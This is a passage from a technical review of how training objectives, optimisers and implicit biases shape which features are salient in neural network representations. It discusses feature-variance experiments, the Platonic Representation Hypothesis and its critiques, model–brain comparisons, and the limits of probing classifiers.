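These theorems describe an ideal that trained models only approach. Marconato and colleagues point out that a softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability, but many sequences never occur in real text, so no model of this kind can match the text exactly. The theorems also cover only the last layer. In principle, the activity inside a network could look nothing like the features it computes. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers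 without decrypting them.

### How training breaks the tie

A contrast between words, such as animals versus plants, has some size p in the word vectors and q in the context vectors. The predictions depend only on the product pq, which has to equal some strength σ. If training also penalises p² + q², the penalty is lowest when p = q = √σ. The variance of the context vectors along the contrast is then proportional to σ. Two contrasts with strengths 4 and 1 therefore get 80% and 20% of the variance between them, and any other split has a higher penalty.

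Gradient descent can reach the same solution without a penalty. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, each side grows at a rate proportional to the other's size, which keeps q² − p² constant as long as the steps are small. If both sides start near zero, they end up nearly equal. But if the context side starts larger, so that q² − p² = 15, a contrast of strength 4 ends with q = 4 and p = 1 instead of 2 and 2. The predictions are the same, but the different starting weights give the context vectors four times as much variance along this contrast.

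### An easy feature and a hard one

By this reasoning, two features that matter equally for a network's outputs should take up equal shares of the variance. But in the small networks described earlier, Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature took up about ten times as much variance as the hard one (whether the sum of four inputs was odd).

The experiment followed up *What shapes feature representations?* by Hermann and Lampinen (2020). There, networks trained on an easy and a hard task together had representations much like those of networks trained on the easy task alone, and very unlike those of networks trained on the hard task alone.

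The easy feature dominated the representations even when networks learned it second. Networks trained on both features at once had learned the easy one almost immediately, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether learning order explained its dominance. They trained networks to mastery on the hard feature before adding the easy one. The hard feature had the larger share of the representation at first, but the easy one quickly overtook it. Over ten random seeds, the easy feature's final lead was smaller than after simultaneous training.

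A network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate values, which vary even among inputs with the same final answer, so a regression from the final answer misses that variation.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a second regression from every possible combination of the four relevant inputs. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features at once, but it vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases reversed slightly in favour of the hard feature. So the original gap arises partly from the order of learning and partly because a hard feature's variance is spread over several patterns.

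The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the networks could output it perfectly, especially while they were improving on the hard one. In networks trained on four features, adding hard features tended to increase the variance of the simpler ones. So a feature can become more salient because of the other features the network has to learn.

These differences in size affected later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy feature.

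### Frequency, position and architecture

Features present in 10% of inputs accounted for less of the representation's variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rarer features effectively get fewer updates, so the network learns them later. But part of the gap follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature's presence moves the representation by a distance d, and the feature is present in a fraction r of inputs, its variance is r(1 − r)d². The variance is therefore 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, even if the network separates present from absent equally well for both.

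In one experiment, transformers read a string of letters and reported eight features in turn. Just before the output, the features reported earlier took up more variance. The order was randomised across 128 datasets, so this didn't depend on which particular features were reported first. In another experiment, transformers answered questions about English sentences. Near the output, the identity of a noun took up far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because a feature with more possible answers has more logits.

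The order of the outputs and the number of possible answers are both part of what the network must predict, so by the definition used here they belong to the objective. Lampinen and colleagues group their effects with the others as biases, but the effects of learning order and of the optimiser are clearer cases of implicit bias.

The order in which a network learns features does not always predict which ones it represents most strongly either. On images of a single object, both plain convolutional networks and ResNets, in which each block adds its input back to its output, learned colour most easily and shape least easily. The plain networks represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets represented shape most strongly. When images contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

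Changing the optimiser gives the most direct evidence that the loss alone doesn't determine how salient a feature is. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, every optimiser that Lampinen and colleagues tried left the easy feature with much more variance than the hard one. With moderate dropout, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) still favoured the easy feature at the end of training, but those trained by Adam, the more common choice, slightly favoured the hard one. The data, network and loss were the same in both cases. But the reversal appeared only once training had fully converged, and transformers trained on more complex data had more consistent biases. Smaller starting weights also somewhat widened the gap in variance between the easy and hard features.

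All these networks were small and trained on synthetic data. Lampinen and colleagues cite one larger study, by Fel and others (2024), which reports that ResNets trained on ImageNet photographs also learn simple features earlier and rely on them more.

### Language models with the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for the effects of implicit bias in language models. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained masked-prediction models until the loss was close to that minimum, then used linear probes to recover parts of the grammar that generated each text. The table compares three representations of text from a random grammar. The first two come from transformers with 235 million parameters, and the third is a list of the correct probabilities for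 every word at every position.

| Representation | Pretraining loss | Probe accuracy, task A (%) | Probe accuracy, task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The list of correct probabilities has the lowest possible loss and the worst probe scores. An ordinary transformer must therefore arrange its representation in a way that helps the probe but isn't needed to minimise the loss.

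The adversarial model is a less natural comparison, because its training included an extra term designed to make the downstream tasks harder. It shows that the same architecture can reach almost the same loss with representations that are worse for those tasks, but not that ordinary training would ever produce them.

Two other comparisons didn't need an extra term. When Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had levelled off, probe accuracy rose by another 1.6% on the grammar text and 4.0% on text from a hidden Markov model. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, by 6.9% on the grammar text. A large network can reproduce a small one exactly by duplicating the small network's weights, so it could have used the same solution, but training found one with higher probe accuracy.

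Liu and colleagues attribute these results to noise in training. Even at the lowest possible loss, the hidden word remains uncertain, so each batch of text still changes the weights. They prove that, with SGD and a small learning rate, this noise gradually moves the weights towards *flatter* solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The proof assumes that the solutions with the lowest loss form a smooth, connected surface. They measure flatness by summing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, so a smaller sum means a flatter solution. The sum was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the adversarial one.

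Flatness can also distinguish between rescaled representations that have the same loss. For the single contrast above, with the squared-error loss ½(pq − σ)², the sum of second derivatives at a minimum is p² + q². The weight penalty adds this same quantity, which is smallest among the minima when p = q. A drift towards flatter solutions would therefore gradually undo an imbalance between p and q left by the starting weights.

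The link between flatness and useful features is mostly a correlation. Liu and colleagues prove it only for a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets, where the flattest solution counts brackets and a less flat one memorises answers using random features. Their proof is for SGD, but they trained their models with AdamW. The probe scores measure decodability, so they don't show which features became more salient. Liu and colleagues say that training a model to the lowest possible loss on large collections of real text was still too expensive, so it is unclear how much these differences matter for ordinary language models.

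### Which part of a goal an agent learns

Rewards can leave even more undecided than word prediction does. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross earns the same reward whether it looks for red objects, crosses, or only red crosses. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to find an object with a fixed colour and shape. Most agents then had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes, and recorded which object it reached first.

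The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and the scores predicted an agent's preference in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, and crosses attracted the agents most strongly. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the second goal's other feature less than it otherwise would have.

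Brown and Young can predict much of this using a model with only a few variables. They interpret its behaviour as a series of projections, in which each stage of training moves the agent's values to the nearest point that satisfies the new goal. A simplified version shows why the order of the stages matters. In this version, all values start at 0, and the agent pursues an object once its values for the object's colour and shape add up to 1.

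| Training | Red | Ring | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After learning to find the red ring, the agent values red at 0.5, so it is 0.5 short of pursuing the red cross. The smallest change that closes this gap adds 0.25 each to red and cross and leaves ring unchanged. Learning the two goals in either order produces an agent that pursues both, but the two resulting agents would choose differently between a blue ring and a blue cross. Gradient descent has a similar tendency in linear regression, where it converges to the solution that fits the data and is nearest to its starting point.

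Brown and Young call a feature salient if it strongly influences the agent's choices in new mazes, not if it accounts for a large share of the variance. They inferred the agents' values from behaviour. They trained one agent per sequence of goals, so individual results may depend on the random seed. The overall patterns are more reliable because they recur across many agents.

### Whether the objective still sets the limits

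One reply to all this evidence is that the objective is still the more basic cause, because implicit bias only selects among the solutions the objective allows. This is largely right for decodability. Rescaling cannot remove a feature that the predictions depend on, or merge two contexts that need different predictions. In Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments, the networks learned both features whatever the training order, because the loss required both.

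The objective constrains salience too loosely to explain much by itself, since topic could account for almost any share of the variance. Large models also stop training well before they reach the lowest possible loss, so the order in which they learn features can affect whether they learn a weak feature at all and how large it becomes.

Implicit bias still depends on the objective. When a contrast splits evenly between word and context vectors, its variance is proportional to σ, which comes from the table of words and contexts that the text and the objective define. A different objective produces a different table, so the same optimiser will give the features different sizes. Comparisons of paired models, such as those in *Seq vs Seq*, can therefore reveal an effect of the objective on salience if the rest of the training procedure is the same.

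However, the size of that effect, and perhaps its direction, could depend on the training procedure. Training with Adam and with SGD under the same loss gave opposite rankings of the same two features, so a result obtained with one optimiser may not hold for another. Researchers could check this by training models on each objective with at least two optimisers and several sets of starting weights, which would be feasible for small models.

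## Similar representations from different objectives, and the comparison with the brain

The comparisons so far focused on differences between networks with different objectives, but some researchers find the similarities more striking. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow more capable, they converge on one way of representing the world, whatever their objective, data or architecture. They expect this even if one network is trained only on images and another only on text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences are likewise partial records of the same events, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure. If so, the objective affects how efficiently a network learns that structure, but has little effect on which features become prominent.

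### Counting shared neighbours

An image model and a language model have no inputs in common, so Huh and colleagues compared them on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair i, let Sᵢ be the k images whose vectors are closest to image i in the vision model, and Tᵢ the k captions whose vectors are closest to caption i in the language model. The similarity score is the share of neighbours that match:

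score = average over i of |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

They used k = 10. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, and two models that agreed on every neighbour would score 1.

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had representations more similar to each other. They cite supporting evidence from *stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. Using this method, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained without labels are closely compatible with networks trained on labels.

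The vision comparison is weaker evidence about objectives than it seems, because 60 of the 78 models the paper lists are ResNets trained by contrastive learning, a joint-embedding method that prevents collapse by pushing the representations of different images apart. These 60 models differ mainly in their training images.

The text–image comparison includes more objectives, but its highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise. The objective also seems to affect the score. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, agreed most with the language models, but less after further training to classify images.

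### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models trained on different objectives form similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and predicting text or matching images amounts to many tasks at once. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best solution, so their solutions should differ less from one another. Finally, networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

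As the paper acknowledges, the argument from size works across objectives only if they have similar best solutions, and whether they do is the point in dispute. Simplicity would also have to explain much of why particular features are salient, because the next-token loss alone doesn't determine which ones are.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for one family of objectives. Suppose a network f learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At the lowest loss,

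f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

where PMI is the same measure of association that word2vec factorises. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do, so the image network and the text network have the same table of PMI values to reproduce. Apart from the constant, all their dot products agree.

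This result constrains the representation more than the theorems about next-token models do, because the same network produces both vectors in the dot product. Stretching any direction therefore changes the dot product and raises the loss. Two ideal networks of this kind can differ only by a rotation (and the constant), so each feature accounts for the same share of the variance in both.

But the argument varies the kind of data and keeps the objective fixed. A network with a different objective could have to reproduce a different table. Real images and sentences also don't match one to one, as Huh and colleagues point out. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most captions leave out nearly everything in the picture. Huh and colleagues do show that the prediction roughly holds in one case, colour. Colours arranged by how often they occur together in images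 form much the same layout as colours in language models, and both layouts resemble human judgements of which colours look alike.

### A perfect score with different salient features

Two models can give every sentence the same nearest neighbours even when different features account for most of the variance in their representations. Suppose the toy representation (3a, b), where a is a sentence's topic and b its tense, and the rescaled version (a, 3b) both have a third coordinate, e. This coordinate represents a small detail that varies slightly from sentence to sentence. In both models, the sentences nearest to any given one share its topic and tense and have the closest values of e. If each combination of topic and tense has at least 11 sentences, the ten nearest neighbours are identical and the score is 1. But topic accounts for about 90% of the variance in the first model and 10% in the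 second.

Linear CKA does detect this difference, though it can be close to 1 for two networks that share only one dominant feature. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours, partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable for their purposes, but distances between unrelated things make up much of a representation's variance, so they matter a great deal for salience.

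### What survives a fairer comparison

Model size can also inflate CKA scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated representations score above zero, and that the score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For random vectors with d dimensions and n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs. The effect is weaker for real representations, but larger models usually have more dimensions, so their scores still tend to rise. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

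Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and recomputing the score 200 times. If τ is the level that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

When the score was the best match across layers, the whole search was repeated on each shuffled set. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after correction.

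They conclude that as networks become more capable, their representations become more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but not in how far apart inputs are. Salience depends on distances, so this result provides little evidence that more capable models are also more similar in which features are salient. The models may still have salient features in common, since the result is mainly about whether similarity grows with capability.

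The neighbours that models share may also reflect only broad categories. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a car may be one of the few other cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. A vision model could then find cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions about the same make of car. The score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though scores between two vision models or two language models held steady.

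*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours among millions lie much closer to the query than ten among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues' results fit this. When they let the number of neighbours, k, grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. The larger collection therefore made the test finer without reducing the models' agreement. Image and text models group examples into similar kinds but arrange the examples within each kind differently, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions removed that difference.

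Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement with vision models stops rising for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. Scores on school mathematics showed no significant correlation with agreement.

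Their most relevant result for salience comes from compressing the representations. When they kept only enough leading principal components to explain 40% of the variance, most models agreed with the vision model as well as before or slightly better. About 100 of the 1,536 to 5,120 directions captured most of the agreement. So the structure that image and text models share lies mainly in high-variance directions, which supports Huh and colleagues' view more than the toy example might suggest. The models could still rank those hundred directions differently by variance. Image and text models also shared only a little over 30% of their neighbours at best, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind of data.

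Untrained models can also have highly similar representations. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the average CKA was 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper infers that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes their representations less similar. Similarity scores, like probe scores, therefore need to be compared with scores from untrained networks.

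*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a philosophical doubt about what a state represents. If a state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen in poor light, correlations alone can't determine whether it represents horses or "horses or dimly lit cows". The problem also applies to two networks with the same geometry, so their agreement doesn't establish that either has captured reality rather than a shared regularity in the data.

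### Similarity that depends on the pictures

Most of these tests measured similarity on one set of inputs at a time. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on others. They computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. They then correlated these similarities between each pair of datasets. A high correlation means that if model A is more similar to B than to C on flowers, the same is probably true on medical scans.

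The average correlation was 0.76, so relationships between models mostly carried over, but how well they did depended on the objective. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent relationships. Relationships between image–text models and supervised classifiers were the least consistent. Architecture made little difference, and model size made less difference than the objective.

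The image–text models were the most alike, regardless of their architecture or training data. The self-supervised models were less alike, but the similarity between any two of them stayed consistent from one dataset to the next. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that captions and labels teach a network particular categories, so its features fit images outside those categories less well.

The title is a stronger claim than a comparison of already trained models can support. Only image–text models had trained on the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a supervised classifier. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between objective and data. They also mention that they took the self-supervised models' representations from a point in the network that may be further from the training task, which could itself make the relationships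 more stable.

Their results count against the idea that all strong models are alike. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. But accurate models had more similar representations on datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, perhaps because only a few features separate one flower from another. Whether capable models seem to converge therefore depends on the images used to test them.

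### Eight classes instead of a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) ran a much better-controlled experiment. They trained networks from scratch on the same ImageNet photographs, with the same architecture and settings, and changed only the labels. The usual task has 1,000 classes. To make coarser classes, they passed the photographs through an existing network, found the principal components of its representations, and split the photographs at the median of each component. Splitting on three components gives eight classes, and splitting on six gives 64.

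They then compared each network with recordings from human and macaque visual cortex by correlating tables of differences, as Yang and colleagues did for pairs of language models. In both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the recordings at least as well as the 1,000-class network did, even though a label with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits, against about 10 for one with a thousand.

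The coarse networks did even better at matching human judgements, collected in 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. A network trained on eight classes matched these judgements more closely than any other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more images. Eight-class networks trained on only about 1% of the photographs still matched the judgements better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

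The results depended on which distinctions the labels drew. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixels, which reflected properties such as brightness and contrast, the networks fitted the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. Because labels derived from CLIP might also pass on some of what CLIP had learned, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and usually indoors or outdoors. The network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on the human brain data and did better on the judgements, though it fell slightly short of the network with CLIP-derived labels.

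This experiment suggests that very different objectives can fit the brain equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular objective. But the objective clearly changed which features were prominent in the representations. In one comparison, the four coarse classes overlapped in the two leading components of the pretrained network used to define them, but separated clearly in a network trained to predict them. In plots of the eight-class network, animals, food and vehicles formed distinct groups, as they did in the human data, while in the 1,000-class network they were more spread out.

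The earlier analysis of the last layer suggests why. The loss directly rewards at most seven contrasts between classes when there are eight classes, and up to 999 when there are a thousand. With eight classes, broad distinctions therefore share the variance with fewer fine ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because reducing the 1,000-class representation to its leading components didn't reproduce the coarse network's fit to the brain.

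Mehta and Bonner suggest a version of the experiment for language, in which a model would predict the next coarse category instead of the next word. None of the work covered here reports such an experiment, but it would show directly how much the salience of features in language models depends on having to choose among tens of thousands of words.

### Does the brain predict the next word?

Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models that predicted the next word better also fitted recordings of brain activity better. They took this as support for *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what comes next. If networks that learn to predict end up resembling the brain, the brain may have learned from the same objective.

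To measure how well a model's representations fit brain activity, researchers give the model the sentences that people read or heard in a scanner. They train a regression to predict the recorded activity from the representations, then test it on held-out sentences. Because the regression can rescale each direction in the representations, it mostly measures whether the features behind the brain's response are decodable from the model, and much less whether they are salient in it.

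Antonello and Huth (2024) reply that prediction may be a good way to discover features that are useful for many purposes. The brain would need such features to understand language even if it never predicted a word. As Huh and colleagues summarise the argument, the generality of the models' representations explains their fit with the brain better than the training task does.

To test this, Antonello and Huth measured how well representations from a range of language models and tasks transfer to other tasks. Representations that transferred widely also tended to fit the brain well. We would therefore expect the correlation that Schrimpf and colleagues found if general usefulness caused the fit to the brain and skill at prediction only accompanied it. Antonello and Huth also found that the layers of a language model that best predict upcoming words are not the ones that best fit the brain. But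 transfer and prediction are correlated, so the test shows that prediction isn't the only possible explanation without ruling it out.

### Following one objective through training

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed the relationship between language models and brain activity through training. They used five sets of brain recordings and eight Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, each saved at 34 points over 300 billion tokens. They first checked the similarity measures by feeding the models random sequences of tokens instead of the sentences people had read. The random sequences scored about as highly as the real text on CKA, so they relied on regression, which separated the two clearly.

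Even without training on any objective, models fit brain data about half as well as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues traced this to the architecture's ability to combine information from several words. Averaging over the words in a sentence gave a better fit than networks that used only the last word.

During training, the fit stayed flat for the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply, and levelled off at around 8 billion. It was strongly correlated with the next-token loss up to 2 billion tokens, and more weakly after that. The fit followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge of the world or their reasoning, both of which kept improving after the fit levelled off.

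AlKhamissi and colleagues link the fading correlation to models becoming better than people at predicting words, which would make their predictions less like human ones. In the larger models, a better fit to the brain late in training tended to go with a worse match to human reading times. The correlation may also fade partly because the fit has levelled off, leaving little variation for the loss to correlate with.

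Larger models didn't fit the brain better either. With 128 units selected from each model, the average fit declined as size increased from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. This is some evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains and models approach the same ideal representation, larger models should fit the brain better. But the decline is only one result from one family of models, and these recordings come from the brain's language areas, which may not use most of the information a large model represents.

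The study can show that better prediction stops improving the fit, but because all the checkpoints were trained on the same objective, it can't show whether models trained on a different one would have fitted just as well.

### Activity before the word arrives

Evidence that seems more direct comes from people listening to a story. A vector for the next word can predict some of the brain activity that occurs before they hear it. Researchers interpret this as *pre-activation*, meaning that the brain has already started to represent the word it expects.

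Recent papers in *eLife* offer a simpler explanation, which is that neighbouring words depend on each other. "Birthday" often follows "happy", so a vector for "birthday" predicts the brain's response to "happy" even if the brain responds only to "happy". Suppose a feature of one word has correlation ρ with the same feature of the next, and the brain tracks only the current word and predicts nothing. The next word's feature will still explain ρ² times as much of the variance in the response as the current word's feature does. With ρ = 0.3, that is 9%.

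To demonstrate pre-activation, researchers would have to show that the next word explains brain activity beyond what the preceding words and sounds explain. This is difficult in natural speech because the next word is related to the words and sounds before it over long stretches, and no model captures all of these dependencies.

Neither the match between language models' features and the brain's nor the apparent pre-activation of upcoming words shows that the brain acquired its features by predicting words. Supporters of predictive processing can still say that learning to predict words is enough to produce features that match the brain's, and that early in training the match improves as the model gets better at prediction. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on language models' representations, such as the fact that people take longer to read unexpected words.

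Antonello and Huth can argue that general features explain why language models fit the brain, without assuming anything about the brain's objective, and the coarse-label networks support a similar argument for vision. Neither argument shows that the brain doesn't predict. The paired next-token and masked models in *Seq vs Seq* would allow a more direct test. If the masked models fitted the brain equally well, the fit would no longer favour predicting upcoming words over predicting masked ones, but word prediction in general could still explain it. Testing that would require a third model, trained on the same text without predicting words.

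## Judging a representation by how well it serves a task

In the regressions that link language models to brain recordings, a representation is good if it helps to predict something else. Researchers judge most representations this way, and a common view is that "good" has no other meaning. On this view, nobody can say which objective produces the better representation without naming a downstream task.

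The argument for judging a representation by a task is that any representation that discards information fails at some task. If a network gives two different sentences the same vector, for example, nothing that reads only the vector can tell them apart. Often nobody cares about that task, but the latent-prediction networks described earlier discarded the one bit that determined the reward.

If a network discards nothing, a powerful enough classifier can recover the sentence from the vector and then do whatever it could have done with the sentence itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that an expressive enough probe can learn any task from a lossless encoding, given enough training data. Raw text is also lossless, so by this standard it is as good as anything a network computes. *Conditional probing* (2021) states the general rule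 that if the classifier can use any function, two representations are equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other.

A ranking of representations therefore depends on the tasks, on what the readout may compute, and on how many labelled examples it gets.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the limit on the readout into a definition. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f gives probabilities for a label Y, either from the representation h or from no input. Then

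H_V(Y given h) = lowest average of −log₂ f[h](Y), over all f in V

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y given nothing) − H_V(Y given h)

The second quantity is the *usable information*, the number of bits by which the representation improves this reader's predictions. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Processing a message can never increase the Shannon information in it, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. A network that makes tense readable by a linear classifier does something similar to decryption. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that features add no information and only make existing information easier to use.

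A small example shows how a ranking can flip. As before, let a be a sentence's topic and b its tense, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One representation is (a, ab) and the other is (b, ab), where ab is the product of a and b. Both are lossless, because multiplying the two coordinates recovers the missing feature. The table gives each representation's usable information, in bits, for a linear classifier.

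| Representation | Topic | Tense | Average with 70% weight on topic | Average with 30% weight on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, ab) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (b, ab) | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The zeros arise because a classifier that only adds weighted coordinates can't multiply them, so its best probabilities for the missing feature are no better than a guess. The first representation is better if topic matters more, and the second is better if tense does. If the classifier can also multiply coordinates, every entry for topic and tense becomes 1 and the two representations are equally good.

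Averaging over every possible task doesn't give a neutral ranking either. Suppose topic (a) and tense (b) are each coded as +1 or −1. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four combinations of topic and tense. A linear classifier can learn 14 of them from the representation (a, b) and fails on the two that depend only on the product ab. It can also learn 14 from (a, ab), where it fails on tense and its opposite. The two representations therefore tie when all tasks count equally, and (a, b) ranks higher only if tense is given more weight than the product, as nearly everyone would do.

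The number of labels used to train the probe can also change how representations rank. In Zhang and Bowman's grammar tests, an untrained network beat an autoencoder when the probe had all the labels but lost to it when the probe had 1% of them.

This argument is hard to fault as an account of usefulness, but other properties of a representation also matter, and the usual tests can fail to detect even its usefulness.

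### Features that a probe finds and the model ignores

A linear classifier gets the same usable information from (3a, b) as from (a, 3b), though topic (a) is salient in the first and tense (b) in the second. Limiting the classifier's weights makes the difference in scale matter. To produce a logit of size m from (3a, b), the classifier needs a weight of m/3 for topic and m for tense, so a penalty on squared weights is nine times as high for tense. Scores from heavily restricted probes therefore partly reflect salience, but they also depend on other things, such as how many directions a feature occupies.

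A high probe score also does not show that the network needed the feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed for tense in new sentences, where guessing would be 50% accurate. In one architecture, the probe scored 82.8% on these networks and 82.9% on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

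Most of that score came from an earlier objective, the one used to pretrain the networks' word vectors. When the researchers started with random vectors instead, the tense score on the full training set fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe of a finished model can therefore detect information learned in an earlier stage of training. Even with random vectors, though, the probe could detect tense about as well when it was useless for the task as when it might have helped.

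In a synthetic version, the network had to detect whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could identify which strings contained "c" far more often than chance, though the letter was irrelevant to the task. Untrained networks also pass on much of their input, so Ravichander and colleagues may overstate the result when they say that the networks learn to encode such properties. Smaller networks retained less, which suggests that useless features survive partly because the network has spare capacity.

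These results count against using probes to infer what a model relies on, but not against using them to find out what a later classifier could read, a use that Ravichander and colleagues recommend.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also succeed by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented *control tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

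They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The first three rows below are for its first layer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, on the second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and is far better at memorising. The last row makes the layers harder to compare, because the first layer has the higher accuracy but the second has the higher selectivity, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. A defender of the task-relative view would say the question is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the representation will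 be used for.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks because a representation that identifies each word already contains what the control task needs, so a good control score does not come from the probe alone. The paper's own method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes a property. The objection suggests that selectivity only rules out one particular shortcut.

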